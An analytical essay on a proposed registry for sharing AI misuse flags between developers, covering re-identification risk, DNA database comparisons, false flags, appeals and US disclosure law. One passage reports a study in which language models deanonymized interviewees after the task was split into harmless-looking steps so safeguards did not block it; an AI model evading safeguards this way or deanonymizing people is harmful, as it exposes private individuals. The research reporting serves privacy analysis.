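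A description of AI use can shrink to one person in a few steps. Suppose 100 million people use AI models, and a record describes someone who wrote about electricity prices in Swahili, from the Nairobi area, on a particular day. The shares below are invented:

| Detail added | Share of users who fit | Expected number who fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writes about electricity prices | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
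| Writes in Swahili | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| Is in the Nairobi area | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Did so on that day | 1 in 10 | 0.05 |

There is about a 95% chance that the record describes only one user, since 0.05 other people are expected to fit it. None of the four details is secret or unusual by itself.

Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, but here they aren't, because people who write in Swahili mostly live in East Africa. If half of the Swahili writers were in the Nairobi area, 25 people would remain after the third step and 2.5 after the fourth. DNA analysts have less trouble with this because the core loci are far enough apart that unrelated people inherit them more or less independently. Nobody has comparable figures for how often topics, languages and habits occur together among AI users, so a developer could easily misjudge how rare a combination is.

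The arithmetic describes real populations fairly well. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites her result. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. In a postal area with 10,000 residents, each person would share a combination with 0.17 others on average, and about 84% would share theirs with no one.

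#### Is there a profile that is rare enough to match but common enough to hide?

A description might be rare enough to match accounts between developers without identifying a person, because the flagged accounts being compared can be far fewer than the users the person could be. Suppose developer B has 10,000 flagged accounts, and a description from developer A fits one user in a million. The chance that it would match any of B's flagged accounts by coincidence is about 1%, but it would fit 100 people if there were 100 million users worldwide. On these figures, the description is useful for matching, and an outsider could not tell which of the 100 people it was about.

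Flagged accounts resemble each other. A description such as "writes scripts for a fake investment firm" might fit one ordinary user in a million but one flagged user in fifty. It would then match 200 of B's flags by chance. To tell those 200 apart, A would have to add details, which would soon eliminate the anonymity set among ordinary users.

If developers check every customer, no value of p works. The 100 million people checked for matches are then the same people a person would hide among, so p has to be much smaller than one in 100 million to avoid chance matches and much larger than that to protect anyone.

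A rival developer also starts with far more information than an outsider. If B had 30 million customers, a one-in-a-million description would fit about 30 of them, and B's staff could read those customers' conversations in an afternoon. They might find the person A had flagged even if B had never suspected that person. When a profile describes behaviour, a search that finds the matching customer also re-identifies the person.

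### Why a unique DNA profile names nobody

CODIS can store profiles that each fit only one person on Earth because someone who stole one would have about 40 numbers and no obvious place to look them up. To identify the person, the thief would need a second record that links the same numbers to a name.

Few outsiders have such records. The FBI lets laboratories disclose profiles mainly to criminal justice agencies and in court. Federal law also permits disclosure for population statistics, research and quality control once a laboratory has removed identifying information, but the FBI's advisory board interpreted this as allowing disclosure only to criminal justice agencies. Commercial ancestry tests usually measure different parts of the genome from those in the FBI's profiles.

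The numbers also contain no information about what a person did. American courts have allowed forensic DNA databases partly on the understanding that the markers identify people and reveal nothing else about them.

Edge, Algee-Hewitt and colleagues (2017), in *Linkage disequilibrium matches forensic genetic records to disjoint genomic marker sets*, tested that understanding. Medical and ancestry databases mostly record SNPs, which are single letters of DNA that vary between people, whereas CODIS records the number of repeats at each locus. The two kinds of record have no markers in common, but they can still be compared because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so the SNPs near a CODIS locus give some information about the number of repeats there.

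The researchers had both kinds of record for 872 people from 52 populations. In their main test, software learned from 654 people how SNPs relate to repeat counts, then tried to match the records of the other 218. The SNPs improved its predictions only modestly. Of the 26 repeat counts in a 13-locus profile, it predicted 15.2 correctly on average, compared with 11.7 for a method that ignored the SNPs. Combined across the profile, however, this weak information was enough to match about 90% of the forensic profiles to the right SNP record. When the software could assume that every profile had exactly one match, it got 98% right.

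In a harder test, only one of all the possible pairs was a true pair, as when someone searches for a single person. Only 45% of true pairs passed by scoring higher than every false pair.

Edge and colleagues also calculated how strong the evidence must be to pick one person out of the 235 million adults in the United States. The odds that two records belong to the same person are one in 235 million before looking at the DNA. Raising them to ten to one in favour requires evidence that is about 2.35 billion times more likely if the records come from one person than if they come from two. One of the 218 pairs reached that level with 13 loci, and 17 (7.8%) did when four of the newer CODIS loci were added.

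Accuracy has improved since then. Gjorgjieva and Rosenberg (2025), in *Toward minimal SNP sets for record-matching with CODIS STR profiles*, used 18 CODIS loci and a reference set drawn from 2,504 people. In the same hard test, with 626 people to tell apart, the median accuracy was 99.8%, and it stayed at about 99% with only 900 well-chosen SNPs. They wanted police to be able to move to newer DNA markers and still search millions of old profiles.

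A forensic profile can also expose a person's relatives. In *Statistical Detection of Relatives Typed with Disjoint Forensic and Biomedical Loci*, Kim, Edge and colleagues (2018) simulated families from the DNA of the same 872 people. They linked a forensic profile to the SNP record of the person's parent or child in 30–32% of cases, and to a sibling's in 35–36%. These tests used only 109 pairs, and the hard version succeeded less than 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues expect accuracy to fall in databases with thousands or millions of people, because these would contain many more possible matches.

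We can no longer assume that a CODIS profile reveals only identity. Someone who also had a large enough SNP database might learn the person's ancestry, some of their health risks and perhaps their name. But all published tests have been far smaller than the national index, and an attacker would first need a copy of that index. Restricted access protects people in CODIS more than any property of the numbers in their profiles. Even if an attack succeeded, the profile would reveal nothing about a person's conduct except that the authorities had once taken their DNA or found it at a crime scene.

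### How a yes-or-no answer can reveal someone

An AI misuse registry could keep its records secret and only answer searches. Geneticists have tried this with beacons, services that answer yes or no to questions such as "Does anyone in your database have the letter A at this position?" *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* counted 23 organisations in the beacon network about two years after its launch in 2015.

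That same year, Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante described a way to tell whether a particular person was in a beacon. The attacker must already have the person's genome, perhaps from an ancestry test. The attacker then asks the beacon about one variant after another.

The N × p calculation shows why rare variants reveal the most. Suppose a beacon covers 1,000 people. If one person in ten carries a variant, about 100 people in the database will have it, and the beacon will answer yes whether or not the target is among them. If one person in 100,000 carries it, the expected number is 0.01. The beacon would then always answer yes if the target, who carries the variant, were in the database, but only about 1% of the time otherwise. One yes multiplies the odds that the target is there by about 100, and a yes for each of two unrelated variants this rare multiplies them by about 10,000.

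Knowing that someone is in the database may reveal a secret, for example if it covers people with a particular disease, even though the beacon never gives out a name or a genome. A more recent paper, *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, deals with rebuilding genomes from the summary statistics that beacons provide.

A beacon that refused to answer questions about rare variants would withhold the answers doctors most need, since common variants are much easier to study without help. According to *Controlling the signal*, researchers and clinicians want access to other organisations' data because they struggle to tell whether a rare variant affects a patient's health.

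A registry that matched descriptions would have the same weakness. B could check on a customer by uploading a false flag that described them. This would work best for unusual customers, because a match could hardly be about anyone else, though unusual offenders would also be the easiest to catch for the same reason.

### Finding people from what they write

People leave DNA wherever they go, but almost nobody publishes their repeat counts. Much of what people make with AI, however, ends up in public. The Kenyan propagandist, for example, used Claude to write tweets meant for the public to read. A description of the tweets' subject and style could lead someone to the accounts that posted them.

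Timing can also give people away. Lermen and colleagues cite research on mobile phone records in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people. If a registry listed when an account was active, someone could compare those times with the times of public posts.

Until recently, an investigator had to do this sort of comparison by hand, which protected most people because it took too long. Three studies published in 2026 tested how much of the work language models can do. All three used a set of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

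Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out 24 in which the scientist talked about published work. Another then searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the most confident answers by hand and concluded that six of the 24 interviews had been matched correctly. Some led to a thesis, which has only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li split the job into steps that each looked harmless.

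Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair point, but people whose accounts a developer had flagged would not have agreed to such a release.

Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists and identified nine, though they too had to judge the answers by hand. They then ran a test with known answers, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, the researchers removed names, account handles and links, and a second model searched the web for the person described. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1–4 per person.

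This test is especially relevant to a registry because the searching model saw only a summary of the posts, without a name, much like the description of behaviour one developer might send another. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate is probably too high for the general public, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. They argue that the share of wrong guesses should be a better guide to real attacks, since a careful attacker can decline to guess when unsure.

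#### Who is easiest to find?

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran a search on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews. They counted an identification only if the model named the same person in at least three of up to four attempts, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 identifications, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can be certain how many of the 43 are correct, but most participants seem to have been safe from this attack.

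To measure accuracy, the researchers created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The best models identified 47–48% of these people. In six of the 15 set-ups tested, answers that the model marked as high or very high confidence were right 89–97% of the time, so an attacker could ignore the rest. Confidence was less reliable for some other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most accurate, was right 97% of the time when it marked its confidence as very high but only 44% of the time when it marked it as high. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

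Averaged across the models, confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's employer, field and publications are easy to search and together usually fit one person, while many actors share the credits for each film. These figures come from people who had chosen to publicise themselves.

In a registry, the risk of re-identification would fall unevenly. A virologist whose questions worried an AI developer would probably have a university web page and a list of papers that a description could lead to, while someone who writes scam scripts under a false name may have left nothing online to find. Scientists would therefore be among the easiest people to re-identify from a flag, and also among the most likely to have had a good reason for asking.

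Identification would do more harm than with a DNA profile, because the description is itself sensitive. Li points out that some interviewed scientists doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employers might not allow. A misuse flag would add an accusation that no court had examined.

#### Does removing details help?

Wen and Li also tested ways of protecting the interviews. They took 143 that at least one model had already solved, which is why the starting figure here is so high, and averaged the results over 12 model set-ups:

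| Protection | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a model predicts will identify the person | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the searching model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking names is the usual way to prepare text for release, but it gave the least protection. At least one model could still identify 85.3% of the people, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases about their roles, projects and dates. A developer therefore could not make a description safe just by deleting proper names.

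Privacy instructions worked best on average but would be the easiest for an attacker to avoid, because anyone running a downloaded model can leave them out. They also affected the model's answer more than its search. In 37% of cases where a model declined to name anyone, it had already found the right name.

### What protection would cost a registry

#### Broader categories

The simplest remedy is to include less detail in each record. In the example of the Swahili writer, a record that gave only the topic and language would fit about 50 users instead of one. Giving the month instead of the day would also help. But each omission makes chance matches more likely, and the developers would have to exchange the omitted details to tell which matches were real.

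Even a record with no description can identify someone. In the registry design outlined earlier, each record has a misuse category and an expiry date one year after upload, so anyone who could read the index could work out when the developer uploaded each flag. Suppose developer A uploads 3,000 flags for fraud in a month and two for suspected work on biological weapons. The fraud flags are too numerous to identify anyone. But if a scientist publicly complains that month about losing access to A's model, one of the two biological weapons flags is probably theirs.

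A registry could reduce this risk with little effort by making all records expire at the end of a quarter and putting the rarest kinds of misuse into one category, such as "severe harm". Matches in that category would have to go to staff who could handle any of them, whether the case involved a virus or an attack on a power grid.

#### Minimum group sizes

A stricter rule would bar any record that fits fewer than a set number of people, such as 20. Organisations that publish statistics often use such rules. Under this rule, the record about the Swahili writer could include the topic and language but not the region.

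The rule would do the most damage where a registry is most needed. Suppose 300 of the 100 million users ask detailed questions about how to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Adding the user's country to the record would cut the group to three if one user in 100 lives there, so the registry would have to leave the country out. If only five people asked such questions, the registry couldn't record the topic at all.

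It would also be hard to enforce. A can count how many of its own customers fit a description, but it doesn't know how many of B's do, and B is unlikely to say.

A large group does not necessarily protect the people in it, either. If the 20 people who fit a record are ordinary users, an investigator may suspect 19 innocent people. If all 20 are flagged users, anyone who learns that a person is in the group also learns that the person was flagged, even without knowing which record is theirs.

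#### Delay

If A waited three months before uploading a flag, the record would be harder to connect with a news report or a burst of tweets. But the registry would then have been useless against the operator of the covert platform for life scientists, who returned within days, and of little help against fraudsters who change accounts every few weeks.

Waiting can also make re-identification easier. Li notes that some of the scientists described work they had not yet published, so a search that fails today may succeed once the paper comes out. Search tools will improve in the meantime. Setting an early expiry date for a profile therefore protects the person better than delaying its upload.

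#### Noise

Differential privacy adds random errors large enough that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the result. This works well for large totals. An error of ten either way would hardly matter to a registry's published monthly total of 3,000 fraud flags, but it would make a total of two biological weapons flags meaningless.

Noise works even worse for individual matches. Suppose developers make 10,000 searches, five of which have a true match, and the registry hides those five by answering yes at random to 1% of the others. Investigators would receive about 105 matches, 100 of them false. They could check each match by contacting the other developer, but this would reveal which five were real, so the noise wouldn't protect anyone from the investigators.

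Falsifying details in a misuse record could also direct suspicion at someone who had never used the model. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes discounted a few mismatched details as transcription errors. When a model had come across the right person but settled on a wrong answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time.

#### Identifiers only

A registry could leave behaviour out of the index and compare only scrambled identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. This design comes closest to CODIS. A phone number is rare enough to match on, and its scrambled form doesn't reveal what the person did. But it protects identity less well than a DNA profile does, because anyone who obtains the key can scramble every possible number and look for a match, and a phone number is much easier to connect to a name.

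A registry that held only identifiers would miss anyone who changed all of them, which probably includes most people with the money and patience to attempt something very dangerous. Their working habits might give them away, but those habits are the least safe information to put in an index.

For fraud and spam, the tradeoff seems worthwhile because there are many offenders, some are careless, and missing one is rarely a disaster. Developers could still compare behaviour after two identifiers matched.

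Missing one case of suspected work on biological weapons could matter more than all the fraud put together, but these cases are few enough to handle without an index. A direct warning, like the one Anthropic gave about the covert platform, can include as much detail as the recipient needs, and nobody else sees it. However, the sender has to know which company to warn.

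## How often would a match point to an innocent user?

A registry that compared only phone numbers and email addresses would still sometimes point a developer to someone who had done nothing wrong. Phone numbers hardly ever match by chance, unlike partial DNA profiles, but the developer that flagged the user may have misjudged them, the number may have a new owner, or the user may have broken a rule that only one company has.

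### When the flag is wrong

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI mistakenly locked some users out of their accounts. It said on its status page that an unspecified issue had caused the suspensions. That afternoon it announced that its services had recovered, but five hours later it was still finding more affected users, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). It finished restoring accounts the next morning.

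If OpenAI had automatically uploaded a flag for each suspension, other developers could have received matches before OpenAI noticed the fault. The employee review proposed earlier would prevent that kind of error, but it would be less help to a scientist whose questions the reviewer misunderstood.

In November Google disabled the account of a developer who was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, its coding tool. Google called this "a mistake on our part" and blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts, not anything he had done with AI. He had his account back within a day, but millions of people had seen his complaint and someone at Google DeepMind had replied publicly (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*), whereas most people have only an appeal form.

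### When the number or account belongs to someone else

A flag that correctly records misuse can still point to the wrong person if it relies on a phone number that has since been reassigned. American phone companies may give a disconnected number to a new subscriber after 45 days, under a rule in the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2019). According to Lee and Narayanan's *Phone number recycling creates serious security and privacy risks*, about 35 million American numbers are disconnected each year, and most go to someone else.

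A recycled phone number often stays linked to its previous owner's accounts. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, checked 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new subscribers and found that 171 were still tied to accounts at popular websites. A banned user has even less reason to update the number on their account, so developer A would probably never learn that it had changed hands.

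The one-year expiry suggested earlier is therefore too long for phone numbers unless A checks them again. The FCC, which regulates American phone companies, ordered the creation of a database that could help. A caller enters a number and a date to find out whether the number has been disconnected since then, and the database returns "yes", "no" or "no data". If A kept the date it last confirmed a number, it could check the database before acting on a match. But callers must certify that they will use the database only for lawful calls and texts, so developers would need the FCC to widen the rule.

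Hackers also take over innocent users' accounts. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in the United States, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents and complained to the Federal Trade Commission, but Meta restored the accounts only after the New York Times intervened, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). If Meta had shared her email address as a flag, other companies would have received an accusation of child exploitation against the victim of the hack.

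### When only one company forbids it

Some flags are correct only under the rules of the developer that made them. In October, Anthropic announced that it would act against people who repeatedly abuse its chatbot, Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*. Another developer may have no such rule. Google can suspend people from Antigravity for routing their login through another company's coding tool. Anthropic also bans accounts created in places where it does not offer its service, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, though the account holder could be a legitimate customer elsewhere.

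CODIS largely avoids this problem because every profile must be tied to a documented crime or a legally authorised sample, and legislatures define both. An AI developer can flag a user under its own policy alone, and it can change that policy at any time.

Most online enforcement works this way. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). A lot of that content may also have been illegal, but the platforms did not have to establish that.

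Developers could reduce these errors by agreeing on a definition for each misuse category and registering only bans that fit one. They could probably agree on a definition of investment fraud fairly quickly, but political propaganda would take longer because a campaign's paid volunteers and a covert influence operation may ask a model for much the same text.

### A worked example

Suppose the registry holds 200,000 records, each about a different person, and 5% of the flags are wrong. Developer B checks every customer against the registry, and 30% of the people in it use B with the same phone number. These figures are invented.

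The registry would report 200,000 × 0.3 = 60,000 matches. The 10,000 wrong flags would produce 3,000 of them, and the 190,000 correct flags would produce the other 57,000. The result changes in proportion to the error rate:

| Share of flags that are wrong | Innocent people matched | Correctly flagged people matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 59,400 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 57,000 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 54,000 |
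| 20% | 12,000 | 48,000 |

Reassigned numbers cause more matches to innocent people. If 4% of the numbers have passed to new owners who are just as likely to use B, only 54,720 of the 57,000 correct matches still point to the right person. The number of innocent people matched rises from 3,000 to 5,280 without any further bad judgements.

The example also assumes that offenders and innocent people are equally likely to match. Offenders are probably less likely to, because they have a reason to change phone numbers. If only 10% of the correctly flagged people used the same number at B, they would produce 19,000 matches. The 3,000 innocent people would then make up about 14% of all matches, although only 5% of the flags were wrong.

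A registry that compared only flags would expose far fewer innocent people. If B wrongly flags one ordinary customer in 1,000, about three of the 3,000 innocent people who use both services would have a flag at each.

That figure holds only if the two companies make unrelated mistakes. If a virologist's vaccine work triggers one company's filter, it may well trigger another's. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its detection systems as versions of Claude prompted or trained to spot particular violations, and rivals could easily train theirs to react to the same topics. If B wrongly flagged one in ten of the people A wrongly flagged, 300 would match instead of three.

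### What appeals reveal about the error rate

Nobody has published the share of AI misuse flags that are wrong. The nearest figures are for bans and appeals at Anthropic. The table combines totals that Anthropic (2025) gave for late 2024 with those that Anthropic gave for late 2025 and Anthropic (2026) for the first half of this year:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
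|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. Its new filters may have been less accurate, or its staff may have become more willing to give people a second chance.

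The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the same six months. If people who did not appeal were innocent at the same rate that appeals succeeded, 10.6% of bans, or about 1.2 million accounts, would have been mistaken. That may be much too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But 0.4% is probably too low, because some innocent people don't bother to appeal or never see the email, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal. The 5% in the worked example falls between these figures, but that doesn't confirm it.

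The totals also include bans for reasons other than misuse, such as an unsupported location, and Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason. A registry that accepted only reviewed cases of serious misuse would have fewer and perhaps more accurate flags.

OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports EU complaints in separate spreadsheets. Its EU suspension figures include some warnings, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so they would overstate how many people had lost access.

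Social media companies reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission, 30% of 165 million appeals over two years led to a reversal. *DSA appeals*, an analysis of official EU data, finds that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. Many of these cases concerned single posts, so they are only loosely comparable to Anthropic's bans. A high reversal rate can mean that a company makes careless decisions or that it takes appeals seriously.

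A Meta spokesman told the New York Times that the company's new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. Without knowing how many mistakes the staff made, nobody can work out how many innocent people the tools ban. He also said that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

### When B flags someone because A did

Two flags on the same person may rest on the same evidence, in which case they are no stronger than one. Circular confirmation happens when participant B flags someone because participant A did, and A then treats B's flag as support for its own.

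In the worked example, 57,000 of the 60,000 matched people are offenders and 3,000 are innocent, so the odds that a matched person is an offender are 19 to 1 before B looks at the accounts. If B's reviewers then read each person's conversations, reach their own decisions, and flag 80% of the offenders and 4% of the innocent people, they will flag 45,600 offenders and 120 innocent people. B's flag is 20 times as likely for an offender as for an innocent person, so it multiplies the odds by 20, to 380 to 1.

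Now suppose B copies all of A's flags. Among the people A flagged, B is equally likely to flag an offender and an innocent person, so the odds stay at 19 to 1, and 3,000 innocent people have two flags instead of one. If A mistakes B's flags for independent findings, it will think one in 381 of the people with two flags is innocent, when the true share is one in 20.

Knowing that A suspects someone may also partly influence B's reviewers, making them read an ambiguous conversation less charitably. If that raised the share of innocent people they flagged from 4% to 40%, B's flag would only double the odds, to 38 to 1. B could limit this effect by having a reviewer record a decision before seeing A's misuse category or evidence. This would go a little further than Lantern's rule that each recipient must do its own review.

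The registry should also tell A when B finds nothing. In the example, B's reviewers would clear 2,880 innocent people and miss 11,400 offenders, so the odds that a person B had not flagged was an offender would fall from 19 to 1 to about 4 to 1. A would then have good reason to recheck its own evidence.

A registry that compared only existing flags would prevent some circular confirmation, because B would have to flag someone before learning of the match. But companies also exchange tips outside any registry. Anthropic investigated the Kenyan propagandist itself after a tip from OpenAI. Its flag would have had its own evidence, but a later match with OpenAI's flag would not have shown that the two companies suspected the same person independently. Each record should therefore show whether another company's suspicion prompted the flag.

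Renewals need the same care. If company A renewed its record because company B still had one, and B renewed its record because A did, both records could last for years without any new evidence. Each company should have to justify a renewal from its own files.

### How could someone challenge a match they cannot see?

Suppose a nurse takes over Mark Evans's old phone number and opens an account with B. B matches her number to A's fraud flag and closes her account. She knows that B banned her, but she has never used A's model and doesn't know that A has a record of her number.

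She would need B to tell her about the match. Developers don't always explain even their own decisions. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons. In *Account Deactivated*, on a support forum, rvarella described being banned on the day of OpenAI's mistaken suspensions and then receiving an automated rejection of an appeal. OpenAI's support staff upheld the ban and declined to give further information. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the ban was justified, and the user said they did not understand what they were supposed to disprove.

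Meta gave a Toronto woman, Jasmine Ault, even less chance to respond. It closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports.

A useful notice from B would include the matched identifier, the misuse category, the flag's date and where to complain. It could leave out the conversations and the detection methods. The nurse could then reply that the flag was from January and she didn't get the number until March.

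#### Someone to contact

B can't correct A's record, and the nurse may not be able to use A's ordinary appeals process. Anthropic, for example, requires people to log in with the banned account to reach its appeal form, so someone without a banned account can't use it.

The registry would therefore need a contact point for people who were never customers of the developer that flagged them. The contact point could text a code to the nurse's phone to check that she controlled the number, then use the record number to forward her complaint to A. She would have to reveal her phone number to the contact point. The rest of the system is designed to avoid such disclosures, but she would be making this one by choice.

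An outside reviewer would also need access to the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between social media companies and their users, had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions by March 2026, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. It decided fewer than 150 after seeing the content, because the platforms mostly failed to send it. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it overturned 35% of those suspensions and ruled for the user by default in the cases it decided without seeing the content. Its rulings do not bind the platforms.

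Courthouse News reported that YouTube refused to give Appeals Centre Europe user data without an agreement that protected privacy, although YouTube has since sent the centre its first pieces of content. Developers should settle such terms before they upload any records. They would also need a faster process, since the centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision.

#### Correcting every copy

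OpenAI promises to reverse its own action after a successful appeal, but that wouldn't reopen an account at another company. If A accepts that its flag is wrong or out of date, the registry would have to delete the record and notify everyone who had received a match to it, much as CODIS administrators warn other laboratories when they remove a record. To do this, it would have to keep a list of who had received each match. B would then have to reconsider its decision without A's flag and tell the nurse the result.

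Even within one company, a restriction on one account can spread to others. In November the developer Ed Andersen complained that Google had frozen his payments account, which stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel being suspended from earning money. B should therefore also check whether it has restricted other accounts because they are linked to the nurse's.

Records should expire even if nobody complains, because many people would never learn of a mistake. For phone numbers, A could try to confirm ownership every 45 days and let the record expire if it fails. This would lose some correct flags, since a banned user is unlikely to answer a text from A.

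### Would notice help real offenders?

Notifying everyone who matched would also alert the offenders a registry is meant to catch, 19 for each innocent person in the worked example. A fraudster who learned that his phone number had led to the match could rent another number, and investigators might lose the chance to find his other accounts.

The harm from telling the user depends on when B does it. While B is watching an account to trace a network, a notice could ruin the investigation. Once B closes the account, the offender knows something has gone wrong, and most would change their phone number anyway. A notice at that point would mainly help careless offenders, who would learn which detail to replace.

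B could therefore delay notifying the user until it acts against the account, but for no more than perhaps 90 days while an investigation is open. Someone outside the investigating team should approve any extension, because the team itself has little reason to end the secrecy.

A user might never find out about a match if B reads their conversations but doesn't restrict their account. B could keep these searches secret permanently to protect its methods, but then users whom A had wrongly flagged wouldn't know to complain, and A might leave the flags in place. If B told cleared users after closing the investigation, it would expose more mistakes, but it would also warn some of the 11,400 offenders whom B's reviewers had missed.

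For suspected work on biological weapons, even a delayed notice might reveal too much. B could instead tell the scientist that the account had been restricted after a safety review, and offer an outside reviewer allowed to see both companies' evidence. The scientist would still have to answer an accusation without knowing its details, but the reviewer could check whether A had misunderstood the research.

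## What may a developer lawfully disclose after a match?

When a CODIS laboratory confirms a match, a federal statute limits who may receive the DNA information and for what purposes. AI developers have no comparable statute. They compete for the same customers and have made promises to them in terms of service and privacy policies. They must also follow privacy laws written without a misuse registry in mind. Before a developer could decide whether to release a name, its lawyers would have to work out whether the law allowed it.

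What a developer may disclose depends partly on who receives it. Under American law, a developer can often give a rival a customer's phone number that it could not volunteer to the police. In an emergency, it can show the police conversations that it could not show the rival.

### Telling another American developer

The main federal law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that carry, store or process communications for the public. It treats the contents of communications differently from records about the customer. Contents include information about the substance or meaning of a message, so both a chat and a summary of it count. Records include names, phone numbers, payment details and times of use.

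The law firm Combs Waterkotte publishes the text of the Act, which forbids covered companies to knowingly divulge contents to "any person or entity" unless an exception applies. The rules for records are looser, except when the recipient is a government body:

| What developer A volunteers | To developer B | To American police |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as a name or phone number | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as the user's consent or an emergency |
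| Conversations, or a summary of them | Only under an exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of A's own rights or property | Only under an exception, such as the user's consent or an emergency |

In the example of Mark Evans, A could tell B when his account was active. But A learned the type of scam and the web addresses from his conversations, so it would need an exception to share them. Even the misuse category arguably reveals what the conversations were about.

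The exception for protecting a company's own rights or property fits distillation, where A is the victim, but fits an investment scam less well because the people losing money are strangers to A. Consent is a more promising basis for disclosure. A could state in its terms that it shares details of confirmed misuse with other developers, although a judge might not accept a clause deep in a long document as consent.

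It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, because courts have long treated what people type into a website as a communication even though only a computer receives it. The panel of lawyers in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably qualify. But Pfefferkorn acknowledges that chatbots became popular long before courts could apply the Act's definitions to them.

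One argument against coverage is that the Act protects stored contents only if the company has no authority to use them for other purposes. In 2024 a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used their customers' content for their own business, though the state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling. The same argument could be made about developers that train models on users' chats. If it succeeded, their promises to users would become one of the main limits on what they could disclose to each other. A cautious developer would follow the Act in the meantime, because users can sue over violations.

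#### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides these limits to let companies share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to identify or describe a threat to a computer system. Companies that follow its rules are safe from lawsuits over the sharing, and from antitrust claims when they share with each other. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

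The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is in force as of early December 2026, under a stopgap that lasts until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

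Even a permanent version would cover only part of a registry. Under the Act, something that only breaks a consumer service's terms is not a cybersecurity threat. An email address used to send malware would probably qualify as an indicator. The Kenyan propagandist's address would not, because his tweets did not attack a computer system. Laura Stone's websites for bogus stockbrokers probably would not qualify either, since they deceive people without breaking into anything.

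#### A list used to refuse service

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to organisations that regularly assemble information about people's character, reputation or habits for others to use in deciding whether to give those people credit, insurance or a job, or for certain other purposes. Those purposes include some transactions that consumers start, so the Act covers companies that keep lists of people who have bounced cheques or misused bank accounts.

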